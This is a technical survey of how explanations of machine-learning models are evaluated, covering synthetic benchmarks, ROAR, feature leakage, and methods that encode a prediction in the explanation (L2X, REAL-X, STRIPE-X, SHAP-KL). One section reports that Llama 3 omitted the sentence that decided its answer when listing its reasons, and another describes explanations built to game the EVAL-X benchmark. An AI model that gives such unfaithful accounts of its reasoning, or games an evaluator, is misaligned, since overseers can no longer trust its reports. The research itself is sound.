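Exact conditional fill-in is impossible for real data, so Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, generate tables from distributions they choose. One option is a normal distribution in which each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 and every pair has the same correlation. If the correlation is 0.5 and one feature equals 1, any other feature has mean 0.5 and variance 0.75. They can therefore draw correct fill-ins for any subset of features and calculate the conditional Shapley values of any model they train.

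They tested a small neural network on data with correlation 0.5. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that estimates conditional values, while ordinary SHAP treats the features as independent. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | Match with true Shapley values | Match with effect of removing one feature | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
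| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| SHAPR | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

The first two columns are correlations. SHAPR had an advantage because it uses conditional fill-in, and so did the reference values. The software can also compute the reference values with marginal fill-in, so the user still has to choose between the two methods.

Controlling the data also lets researchers change one property at a time. When Liu and colleagues increased the correlation between features, explanations generally became less accurate. On one dataset, the agreement between LIME's attributions and the effect of removing single features fell by as much as 90% when the features were almost perfectly correlated.

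To get closer to real data, they copied the correlations between 11 chemical measurements of wine and gave each synthetic wine a quality rating based on the most similar real wines. For a decision tree trained on this data, SHAPR matched the true Shapley values better than any other method, with a score of 0.945. Yet its ROAR score was 0.549, below the 0.698 for random scores, so a researcher using ROAR alone would have rejected it.

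### Gradients of ordinary and robust networks

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, asked whether pixels with large gradients are more useful for classification than pixels with small ones. They adapted ROAR by retraining one network on images that show only the top-ranked share $k$ of pixels and another on images that show only the bottom-ranked share:

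$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative result means the ranking is backwards. The pixel rankings used only the gradient's magnitude, so the problem with negative attribution scores that Cai and colleagues found in ROAR can't explain the results.

They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the small change to an image, within a fixed size limit, that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image.

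For ResNets with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and on ten broad groups of ImageNet classes, DiffROAR was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. The gradients of a simple fully connected network, also with ordinary training, ranked pixels better than random on photographs of house numbers, but not on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores at every $k$ on all four datasets, and training with larger adversarial perturbations raised the scores further. For three other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the scores at $k=20\%$ were about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training.

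Part of this improvement could come from leakage. Heatmaps of robust networks tend to follow the shapes of objects, so a retrained network may recognise the outline of the mask. Shah and colleagues got the same results when they replaced pixels with noise instead of zeros, but noise also leaves the mask visible.

#### BlockMNIST

Their second experiment uses BlockMNIST and needs no retraining. Each image consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same in every image. Both kinds of network were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they were clearly using the digit.

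The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted only the digit. They concluded that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images, and they called this feature leakage. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion had the same problem.

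#### Why robustness helps

A simplified version of their data shows the mechanism. Each input has ten features. One of the first five, chosen at random, is $+1$ or $-1$ and gives the class, and the other nine are zero. An ordinary network can solve this by adding up the first five features:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

If the signal is in $x_3$, the gradient is still 1 for all five features. Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have gradients like this when it separates the classes by the largest possible margin.

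But $f$ is easy to fool. If $x_3=1$ and someone lowers each of the five features by 0.35, the output falls from 1 to $1-5\times0.35=-0.75$, which is the wrong class. A more robust classifier ignores small values:

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl[\max(0,\,3x_i-1)-\max(0,\,-3x_i-1)\bigr]$$

The same change lowers its output from 2 to $0.95-4\times0.05=0.75$, which still gives the right class. Before the change, the gradient of $g$ is 3 for $x_3$ and 0 for every other feature, so it correctly identifies the signal.

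Shah and colleagues prove that $g$ has this kind of gradient, but only conjecture that adversarial training produces $g$. They state the conjecture for changes of nearly 0.5 per feature, where it can't be exactly right for this example. With five possible positions, changes above 0.4 can make $g$ misclassify an input, while a classifier that ignores values below 0.5 stays correct until the changes reach 0.5. That classifier's gradient also picks out only the signal, so the explanation still holds.

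*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a more general account. If each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst change raises the loss by approximately

$$\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Adversarial training acts like a penalty on the total size of the gradients, and penalties of this form tend to push many values to zero.

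It is debatable whether feature leakage is an error. The gradient of $f$ correctly shows that a signal in an empty position would change the output. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but a user who sees the square pattern highlighted will probably think the network relied on it.

#### The cost in accuracy

The robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images. A developer building a new classifier can accept this loss in exchange for a network that is harder to fool and has more informative gradients. Like other kinds of retraining, this doesn't help someone who must explain a network already in use, because a robust replacement may not use the fragile but useful clues that the original relies on.

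The size of the trade-off depends on the training method. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) does adversarial training without changing the image regions that a person or another model has marked as meaningful. This improved accuracy on ordinary images while keeping much of the robustness. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training made heatmaps sparser and steadier when the input was noisy, but could make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training restored this stability without lowering fidelity as measured by ROAD.

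### From artificial data to photographs

Even on artificial data, a model may ignore the feature that the designers intended it to use. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) calculates the right attributions for synthetic tables from the formula that generates the labels. It tests methods only on the examples that the network classified correctly, which number between about 840 and 921 out of 1,000. But a network can classify an example correctly without having learned the formula, so a faithful explanation could still score lower. FunnyBirds avoids this problem by measuring each part's effect on the network. BlockMNIST shows which block the networks used, but not which strokes of the digit.

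The more realistic the test data, the less is usually known about the right answer. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured birds, but the networks learned to ignore these details and the results hardly changed. The researchers therefore kept the cartoon style, though they also recommend testing on natural images. *FunnyNodules* (2025) brings this kind of test closer to medicine by using abstract shapes that resemble lung nodules. A fixed rule determines the diagnosis from properties such as roundness and edge sharpness. A network trained on real scans could depend on clues that no such rule includes.

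Yang and Kim argue that a method which fails an easy artificial test will probably fail on harder, natural images. But different artificial tests can favor different methods. With a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did better than integrated gradients on all three of Yang and Kim's tests, while on FunnyBirds, with the same type of network, integrated gradients scored 0.81 overall and Grad-CAM 0.69. Object size may explain the difference. The objects pasted into Yang and Kim's images were a third to half the size of the scene, large enough for Grad-CAM's coarse maps to locate, whereas a beak or an eye in FunnyBirds takes up only a small part of the image.

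## A digit classified from one pixel: explanations that encode the prediction

Most attribution methods explain an input by running the model on many altered copies of it. L2X and INVASE instead train a network, called the selector, to pick the important features of any new input in a single pass. A second network, the predictor, receives only those features and predicts the label.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues had L2X select one pixel from each MNIST image. Its predictor still identified 96.0% of the handwritten digits, compared with 97.8% for a network that received whole images. One pixel's brightness contains very little information about the digit, but the selector had picked pixels in different places for different digits, and the predictor had learned which place meant which digit. Researchers call this an encoding explanation because the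 choice of features conveys the prediction.

### One objective for two networks

L2X and INVASE train both networks to maximise the same quantity. For an input $x$ with label $y$, the selector outputs a mask $s$, and the predictor $q$ receives the masked input $m(x,s)$:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\log q(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda R(s)\bigr]$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions, the second penalises the number of selected features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. INVASE uses this form, while L2X has no penalty and fixes the number of features in advance.

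The objective doesn't require the predictor to use the values of the selected features. The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit itself and encode the answer in the mask.

Jethani and colleagues prove that, if the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution under a penalty for selecting features selects at most one. With $D$ features, there are $D$ masks that keep exactly one feature, so each of the $K\le D$ classes can have its own mask. The selector works out the class and outputs its mask, and the predictor reads the class from the mask. The predictions are already perfect, so selecting more features would only increase the penalty.

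An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and encoding its class takes only ten masks. Allowing up to two pixels per mask gives 307,721 masks, enough to encode many levels of confidence as well as the class, so the same approach also works when the input doesn't fully determine the label.

The proof assumes that a special token marks removed features, so the predictor can determine the mask exactly. L2X instead sets removed features to zero, which can make a selected black pixel look like a removed one. The 96% accuracy shows that this ambiguity didn't prevent the explanations from encoding the prediction.

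### Features that only decide which others matter

Joint training can also hide a feature that affects every prediction. In one artificial dataset, the label depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $x_{11}$ is negative, and on $x_3$ to $x_6$ otherwise. A complete explanation should always include $x_{11}$. But if the selector shows $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the first case and $x_3$ to $x_6$ in the second, the choice of set reveals the sign of $x_{11}$. The predictor then does equally well without $x_{11}$, and leaving it out lowers the penalty.

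Jethani and colleagues call such features control-flow features. They prove that the best solution omits them whenever the label comes from a tree of such decisions and each branch ends in a different set of features. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, a heart scan may best predict the risk of death, but if troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that shows only the scan or the X-ray leaves out the troponin result that determined which one to use.

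### EVAL-X and REAL-X

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X. During training, each feature has a 50% chance of being removed, regardless of the input. An ideal evaluator trained this way returns the distribution of the label given the values of the kept features, by the earlier proof for random masks. They test an explanation by giving EVAL-X only the selected features. EVAL-X cannot learn the selector's code because its training masks did not depend on the digit.

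REAL-X, their own selection method, trains its predictor in the same way, then trains the selector to find a few features from which this predictor does well. As a control, they built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation technique as REAL-X but trains the two networks jointly. The table shows accuracy on MNIST:

| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
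| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

The last figure is roughly what a classifier gets by always answering "1". BASE-X encoded some 1s and 7s by selecting only a few pixels or none.

Two choices in the experiment favoured REAL-X. First, REAL-X optimises against the same kind of predictor that EVAL-X uses for scoring. Second, Jethani and colleagues gave each method the smallest selection that kept accuracy within 5% of the full network's. A method that encodes the prediction in its choice of pixels can meet this condition with a single pixel, so L2X might have encoded less with a larger selection.

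They also tested the methods on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor and 54.0% with EVAL-X. BASE-X's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 51.7%, and REAL-X was more accurate than all the joint methods under EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. These rankings show that REAL-X's selections were medically sensible, but not that they matched what a classifier used. This criterion also favours selections that cover more of the heart.

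On three artificial datasets with control-flow features, REAL-X selected the control-flow feature every time. The other methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time, although they would omit it at the optimum. Jethani and colleagues attribute these selections to incomplete training in INVASE and to a limit in L2X that allowed more features than it needed.

On the dataset described above, EVAL-X accuracy was almost the same for REAL-X (68.6%) and BASE-X (68.5%), even though BASE-X left out $x_{11}$ in 65% of cases. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the predicted probabilities separate the classes, differed slightly more, at 0.774 for REAL-X and 0.762 for BASE-X. EVAL-X accuracy is therefore much better for detecting explanations that encode the prediction in pixel positions than for detecting those that omit a control-flow feature.

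These datasets were small enough to check EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for each subset of the 11 features. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than the separate models but ranked the methods in mostly the same order. L2X and INVASE swapped places on one dataset.

### Why retraining can learn the code

Networks retrained for ROAR can learn such a code, just as Rong and colleagues' networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs from masks alone. In the extreme one-pixel case, a new network trained on L2X's selected pixels would receive the same kind of input as L2X's own predictor, which reached 96% accuracy. Keep-and-retrain would therefore rate the single pixel as an almost perfect explanation.

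### Label leakage and feature leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, replaced the informal idea of a code with two conditions. Let $S$ be the set of selected features and $x_S$ their values. A selector has no label leakage if

$$p(y\mid x_S)=p(y\mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose } S)$$

for every selection that can occur. It has no feature leakage if the same holds for the values of the unselected features:

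$$p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)=p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose } S)$$

In both cases, learning that the selector chose $S$ should add nothing to the values themselves. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y\mid x_S,\ \text{chose }S)=p(y\mid x_S)\,\frac{p(\text{chose }S\mid x_S,y)}{p(\text{chose }S\mid x_S)}$$

so label leakage is absent exactly when the fraction is always 1. The same argument applies to the unselected features. A selector is therefore free of leakage if and only if its probability of choosing $S$ depends on nothing except $x_S$.

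Suppose the label is the sum of two coin flips, each 0 or 1. A selector shows the first flip when both are 1, the second flip when only one is 1, and nothing when both are 0. Anyone who knows this rule can work out both flips and the label, even though the explanations hide five of the eight flip values across the four possible cases.

#### Revealing features one step at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues designed a method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), that cannot leak:

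1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Decide whether to stop, using only the values revealed so far.
3. If not, choose one or more further features on the same basis, reveal them and return to step 2.
4. When the process stops, predict the label from the revealed features.

Once SUWR reveals a feature, it never hides it again. Hidden values never influence its decisions, so it has to make the first choice without any information about the input. When it classified a picture of trousers from two patches of nine pixels, for example, the choice of the first patch could not depend on the picture.

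This restriction applies beyond SUWR. Suppose a selector must show exactly one of two features, and every combination of their values is possible. Without leakage, the probability of showing each feature can depend only on that feature's value. Changing $x_1$ therefore can't change the probability of showing $x_2$, and because the two probabilities add up to 1, it can't change the probability of showing $x_1$ either. So a one-feature explanation without leakage can't adapt to the input.

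SUWR can't reproduce every selector without leakage, although Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that it can when every combination of values is possible. In a small counterexample, three coin flips are arranged in a circle, and the label is whether they are all the same. If they aren't, a 0 is followed clockwise by a 1 in exactly one place. The selector shows those two flips, or all three if they are the same. Its choice depends only on the values it shows, so nothing leaks. SUWR can't reproduce this selector because it has to reveal some flip first, and the selector hides each of the three in some cases. The selector shows 2.25 flips on average, while SUWR needs 2.5 to determine the label. SUWR's guarantee against leakage still holds, but its explanations may be longer than necessary.

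#### Performance that is impossible without leakage

To test existing methods, Oosterhuis and colleagues used five pairs of coin flips as features. The label was the square of the number of pairs in which both flips were 1. Because they knew the whole distribution, they could closely approximate the best accuracy possible without leakage for any number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all beat this limit, so they leaked. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features. SUWR stayed close to the limit without crossing it.

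Avoiding leakage didn't reduce accuracy on new data. On the artificial dataset in which $x_{11}$ decides which features matter, SUWR's area under the ROC curve was 0.810, compared with 0.748 to 0.792 for the other four. Oosterhuis and colleagues think the others overfitted because leakage gives a model more ways to fit its training data.

The result for REAL-X is possible because its selector sees the whole input, even though its predictor trains on random masks and can't learn a code. The selector can choose features whose values happen to lead the predictor to the right answer, even if those features aren't the reason that answer is right. In a film review that begins "my day was terrible", a selector might pick "terrible" to signal a negative opinion expressed elsewhere in the text.

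### Encoding as conditional dependence

That example comes from Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They define $E_S$ as 1 when an explanation selects exactly the set $S$ and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for selections that occur with positive probability,

$$y \not\perp E_S \mid x_S$$

meaning that the label still depends on whether the explanation selected $S$ once the values in $S$ are known. This is the same requirement as the label-leakage condition, apart from events of probability zero. The two papers disagree only about feature leakage, which Puli and colleagues allow if it reveals nothing about the label.

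A slightly extended version of their example shows the difference. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be independent coin flips. If $c=1$, the label equals $a$ with 90% probability, and if $c=0$, it equals $b$ with 90% probability. Flip $d$ is irrelevant. The two probability columns assume that the $a$ or $b$ on display is 1:

| Features shown | Probability of label 1 from the values | When the selection rule is also known | Label leakage (encoding) | Feature leakage |
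|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | No | No |
| $a$ if $c=1$, otherwise $b$ | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| $a$ if $d=1$, otherwise $b$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| $c$, plus $a$ if $c=1$ or $b$ if $c=0$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | No | No |

Using $d$ to choose between $a$ and $b$ reveals $d$, so Oosterhuis and colleagues would reject that explanation. If the selector flipped its own coin instead of reading $d$, the explanations would look the same but satisfy both definitions. The narrower definition seems sufficient for someone who only wants to know what predicts the label. The broader one matters when the explanation is supposed to keep unselected features private or guarantee that they played no part in the selection.

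#### Which scores detect encoding

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) showed that explanations could exploit EVAL-X. One procedure built explanations from words that correlate with the label a model had predicted, using no other information from the model. As these explanations grew longer, EVAL-X accuracy rose to 92.5%, the same as the model's own accuracy. A second procedure queried EVAL-X directly and picked words that made it return the desired label.

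Puli and colleagues therefore distinguish two standards for a score. A score is a weak detector if it never gives its best possible value to an encoding explanation, and a strong detector if it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

ROAR isn't even a weak detector. If the explanation in the example above shows $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$, removing the selected flip leaves $c$ and the irrelevant flip, which together carry no information about the label. ROAR therefore gives this explanation the best possible score, even though it hides $c$. The same happens with FRESH, which Puli and colleagues treat as a version of the test that deletes the selected features instead of masking them. The test fails because $c$ alone doesn't help predict the label, so leaving it in the input doesn't worsen the explanation's score. The retrained network doesn't learn any code in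 this case.

EVAL-X is a weak detector when its score is the average log probability of the correct label. An explanation gets the best possible score only if the selected values predict the label as well as the whole input does. Because the selection is computed from the input, knowing which features were selected then gives no further information about the label, so the explanation can't be encoding.

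But EVAL-X isn't a strong detector. The encoding explanation, which shows $a$ or $b$ while hiding $c$, scores $0.9\log0.7+0.1\log0.3=-0.44$, compared with $-0.33$ for also showing $c$ and $-0.61$ for always showing $a$. If an explanation may contain only one feature, the encoding explanation scores highest. REAL-X maximises almost the same quantity, and when Puli and colleagues restricted it to one feature in a similar simulation, it made the encoding choice for at least 80% of inputs.

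Accuracy is even less suitable than log probability. In this example, EVAL-X is 90% accurate whether or not the explanation shows $c$, because hiding $c$ lowers EVAL-X's confidence without changing its prediction. This may be why BASE-X and REAL-X had nearly the same EVAL-X accuracy on the artificial data.

These results assume a perfect evaluator. If EVAL-X wrongly associates one irrelevant feature with class 0 and another with class 1, a selector can get a perfect score by showing EVAL-X whichever feature it associates with the correct class.

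#### STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues correct EVAL-X by subtracting a penalty for encoding:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb E\bigl[I(E_S;y\mid x_S)\bigr]$$

The expectation measures how much information the selection adds about the label beyond the selected values. It is zero exactly when the explanation isn't encoding. Estimating it requires another model that predicts whether the explanation would choose those features, both from their values alone and from their values together with the label.

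In the coin-flip example, the explanation that hides $c$ adds 0.10 nats. With $\alpha=20$, the weight used in the experiments, its score falls from $-0.44$ to about $-2.5$, while the non-encoding explanations keep their EVAL-X scores.

The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector shows that, for any given encoding explanation, STRIPE-X will rank it below every non-encoding one if $\alpha$ is large enough. But the required $\alpha$ grows as the amount of encoding shrinks, and no single value works for every explanation. With $\alpha=20$, an explanation that is complete for nearly all inputs and encodes for a few can still outrank one that always shows $a$, though many users would prefer that ranking anyway.

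To test the scores on images, Puli and colleagues combined two animal photographs with coloured patches. The colour determined which animal gave the label, cat or dog. They compared two non-encoding explanations with three that encode. Higher is better in every column:

| Explanation | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
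| Relevant animal without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Patch that best suggests the right label | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Top or bottom colour patch, chosen by the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X gives the position-based code the lowest score, as it did on MNIST, but scores the other two encoding explanations higher than always showing the bottom animal. STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding explanations below both non-encoding ones. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always selected the relevant animal and left out the colour.

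#### Llama 3 leaves out the deciding sentence

A language model that explains its own answers can also encode its prediction in the explanation. Puli and colleagues wrote 10,000 short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. A second sentence either left the review as it was or contained an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and for the words it had used to decide.

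In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence. Changing that sentence often changed which adjective the model listed, so the sentence affected the explanation without appearing in it. On the five most common selections, STRIPE-X was $-2.78$, far below the $-0.69$ that even an uninformative explanation gets if it doesn't encode the prediction.

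The prompt may have contributed to the omission. Its instructions were to include every word Llama 3 had looked at, but also to select as few words as possible. A prompt without the second instruction would show more clearly whether the model tends to leave out such sentences.

### Attacking the code and hiding the mask

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu et al., 2025) studies the same problem, label leakage, under another name, in text classifiers whose selector and predictor are trained together. In one beer review, the selector picked only a full stop to explain a positive rating. If it picks full stops mostly from positive reviews, the predictor learns that a full stop means "positive", even if full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews.

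Their remedy adds a third network, an attacker, which selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong answer. A predictor that relies on full stops is easy to fool, because negative reviews contain them too. The predictor then learns to return equal probabilities for whatever the attacker selects, which removes the reward for using the code. On text and graph datasets, this method selected better explanations than other recent methods of its type.

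Another experiment by Liu and colleagues is less convincing. They trained a selector to pick 10% of each text without regard to accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, while one trained on full texts got only about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned spurious patterns. But that predictor did much worse on validation data, so it may have memorised the training fragments. The 58% may also underestimate how much sentiment the fragments contained, since the second predictor was never trained on such fragments.

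*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) keeps joint training but makes the mask harder to detect. It replaces part of each feature with a random draw from that feature's distribution, and the selector controls how much. This prevents codes that rely on a fixed fill-in. For example, if a shop sells ice cream only at 25°C or above, a joint system could show the temperature on cold days and replace it with zero on warm ones. The predictor would learn that zero means "warm", and half the explanations might omit the only feature that matters. If the system fills in random temperatures instead, a removed value no longer stands out.

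Random draws can still reveal the mask when features are correlated, because they create unlikely combinations. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features, and their method outperformed earlier ones across a range of tests.

Ellinson and colleagues also list REAL-X as free of information leakage, by which they mean that the predictor can't exploit the pattern of removed features. This is true of REAL-X. Both 2024 papers found that REAL-X leaks, but their definitions also count information that the selector passes on by choosing suitable values.

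Hiding the mask doesn't remove this second kind of leakage. In the coin-flip example with a limit of one selected feature, the selector keeps $a$ if $c=1$ and $b$ if $c=0$, and replaces every other flip with a new random one. The result is indistinguishable from ordinary coin flips. The predictor can still predict the label with 90% accuracy when the first two flips agree, but does no better than chance when they disagree. Its average log probability is $-0.51$, better than the $-0.61$ from always keeping $a$, so training would still favour the explanation that hides $c$.

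## Explanations computed for one class: label leakage in SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM

SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM don't train a selector, but they can also hide evidence that affects a prediction, because they explain the score of one class at a time. They rank features that support that class above features that count against it, so a display of the top features leaves out evidence for the other classes. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call these methods class-dependent because their scores $e(x,c)$ depend on both the input $x$ and the chosen class $c$. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are also class-dependent. The scores $e(x)$ of a class-independent method depend only on the input.

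Grad-CAM discards the opposing evidence itself. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define the map for class $c$ as

$$L^c=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Bigr)$$

where $A^k$ is one of the feature maps in a late layer and $\alpha^c_k$ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map. They set negative values to zero on purpose, because they wanted only the regions that raise the class score. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too.

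LIME computes negative scores, but *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced it, showed only the patches with positive scores in its image example. The network gave "electric guitar" 32%, "acoustic guitar" 24% and "Labrador" 21%, and each class got its own picture with the rest of the photograph greyed out. The picture for "electric guitar" shows why the network might choose that class, but not that the network gave the other classes a combined probability of 68%.

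### A patient with three findings

In an invented example, half of a clinic's patients have flu. Fever is three times as common in patients with flu as in those without it, and a cough is twice as common. A flu test gives the right result 80% of the time in both groups. Within each group, fever, cough and the test result are independent.

One patient has a fever, a cough and a negative test. The odds of flu are $3\times2\times\tfrac14=1.5$, a probability of 60%. Given only the fever and cough, the odds are $3\times2=6$, a probability of 86%.

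The Shapley values for the log odds of flu are $\log 3=1.10$ for the fever, $\log 2=0.69$ for the cough and $-\log 4=-1.39$ for the test. An explanation that shows only the two features with the highest values therefore includes the fever and the cough but omits the test, which makes a 60% prediction look like an 86% one.

The fill-in is correct here, since 86% is the right probability for patients with a fever and a cough whose test results are unknown. The error comes from ignoring how these two findings were selected for the explanation. A positive test would have scored 1.39 and ranked first, so a reader who knew the rule could infer that the test was negative and recover the 60%, but nobody could do this for a photograph with hundreds of patches.

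If we explain "no flu" instead, every score changes sign. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) shows this symmetry for the type of model used here. The top two findings are then the test and the cough. On their own, they give "no flu" a probability of 67%, although the full prediction is 40%, so whichever class we explain looks like the probable one.

### True class and predicted class

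Suppose a researcher tests these explanations and computes each one for the patient's true class. Of the patients with these three findings, 60% have flu and get the explanation that suggests 86%. The other 40% get the one that suggests 67% for "no flu". The average log probability of the correct answer is

$$0.6\log0.86+0.4\log0.67=-0.25$$

compared with $0.6\log0.6+0.4\log0.4=-0.67$ from all three findings. Two findings seem to predict better than three because the answer helped to choose them.

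Jethani and colleagues' first lemma says that this can happen on average over a whole dataset. For some class-dependent methods and some data,

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\log p(y\mid x_{\text{top}})\bigr]>\mathbb E\bigl[\log p(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

where $x_{\text{top}}$ contains the values of the top-ranked features for the true class $y$. In their hospital example, a patient has a 55% chance of readmission, but the chance appears to be 80% if the explanation omits "denies" from "denies chest pain".

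The second lemma says that class-independent methods always satisfy the opposite bound:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\log p(y\mid x_{\text{top}})\bigr]\le\mathbb E\bigl[\log p(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

This follows from the data processing inequality, because the method computes the explanation from $x$ without using $y$. The left side also leaves out any information carried by the choice of features, which can only lower it further.

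The bound also covers explanations of the predicted class, because the model computes that class from $x$. But the bound holds only on average, and by the third lemma, such an explanation can still make the predicted class look too likely for some inputs. In the proof, $x_1$ is 1 in 80% of inputs and $x_2$ is 1 in half of them. The predicted class has a probability of 100% when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and 50% otherwise. The explanation shows only $x_1$ when $x_1=1$ and only $x_2$ when $x_1=0$. The correct probability is therefore 50% at both $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, but the explanation shows $x_1=1$ at the first, which implies 75%, and $x_2=0$ at the second, which implies 90%.

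This lemma is weaker than it sounds, because an explanation that always showed $x_1$, whatever the class, would also suggest 75% at $(1,1)$. Any method that leaves out an informative feature will overstate some predictions and understate others. Ranking by support for one class is a particular problem because the errors tend to go in the same direction, as in the flu example.

### Scoring features by the whole prediction

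As an alternative, Jethani and colleagues propose SHAP-KL, which values a set of features by how well it reproduces the probabilities of all the classes:

$$v(S)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_S)\bigr)$$

A surrogate trained on random masks supplies both distributions. The best possible value is zero, and a feature set's value falls if it makes a class look either too likely or too unlikely. SHAP-KL divides this value among the features with the usual Shapley formula. A faster version, FastSHAP-KL, trains a network to output the scores in one pass. Jethani and colleagues call SHAP-KL, FastSHAP-KL and REAL-X distribution-aware.

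For the flu patient, the divergence from the full prediction is:

| Findings shown | Probability of flu | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 60% | 0 |
| Fever and cough | 86% | 0.198 |
| Fever and test | 43% | 0.059 |
| Cough and test | 33% | 0.148 |
| Cough only | 67% | 0.010 |
| Fever only | 75% | 0.054 |
| Test only | 20% | 0.382 |

The best pair is the fever and the test, but SHAP-KL doesn't rank it highest. It scores the fever 0.061, the cough 0.038 and the test −0.079, so the top two are still the fever and the cough, which together give a prediction of 86%. The test scores low because Shapley values average over all subsets, and the test alone gives a prediction far from 60%.

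*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain this. It shows that when a feature is added to a set, its contribution under SHAP-KL is the average rise in the log probabilities of the classes, weighted by the probabilities the model predicts from all the features. When the model is 99% sure of a class, that class gets 99% of the weight. So although SHAP-KL is class-independent by definition, it can behave much like an explanation of the predicted class when the model is confident.

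The table also shows that no ranking can be best at every length, because the best single finding, the cough, isn't part of the best pair. Jethani and colleagues make the same point with a different example and warn against calling the top-scoring features "the most predictive" ones.

*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) also explains the whole distribution, but without reducing it to a single divergence. The paper treats the class probabilities as parts of a whole and proves that its version of the Shapley value is the only one that satisfies extended forms of three standard Shapley axioms.

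### Tests on heart, eye and hospital records

Jethani and colleagues compared ten methods on three medical tasks:

- detecting a conduction fault called right bundle branch block, using 21,430 electrocardiograms (ECGs);
- grading diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale, using 88,702 photographs of the retina;
- predicting readmission within 30 days, using 5,926 hospital discharge summaries.

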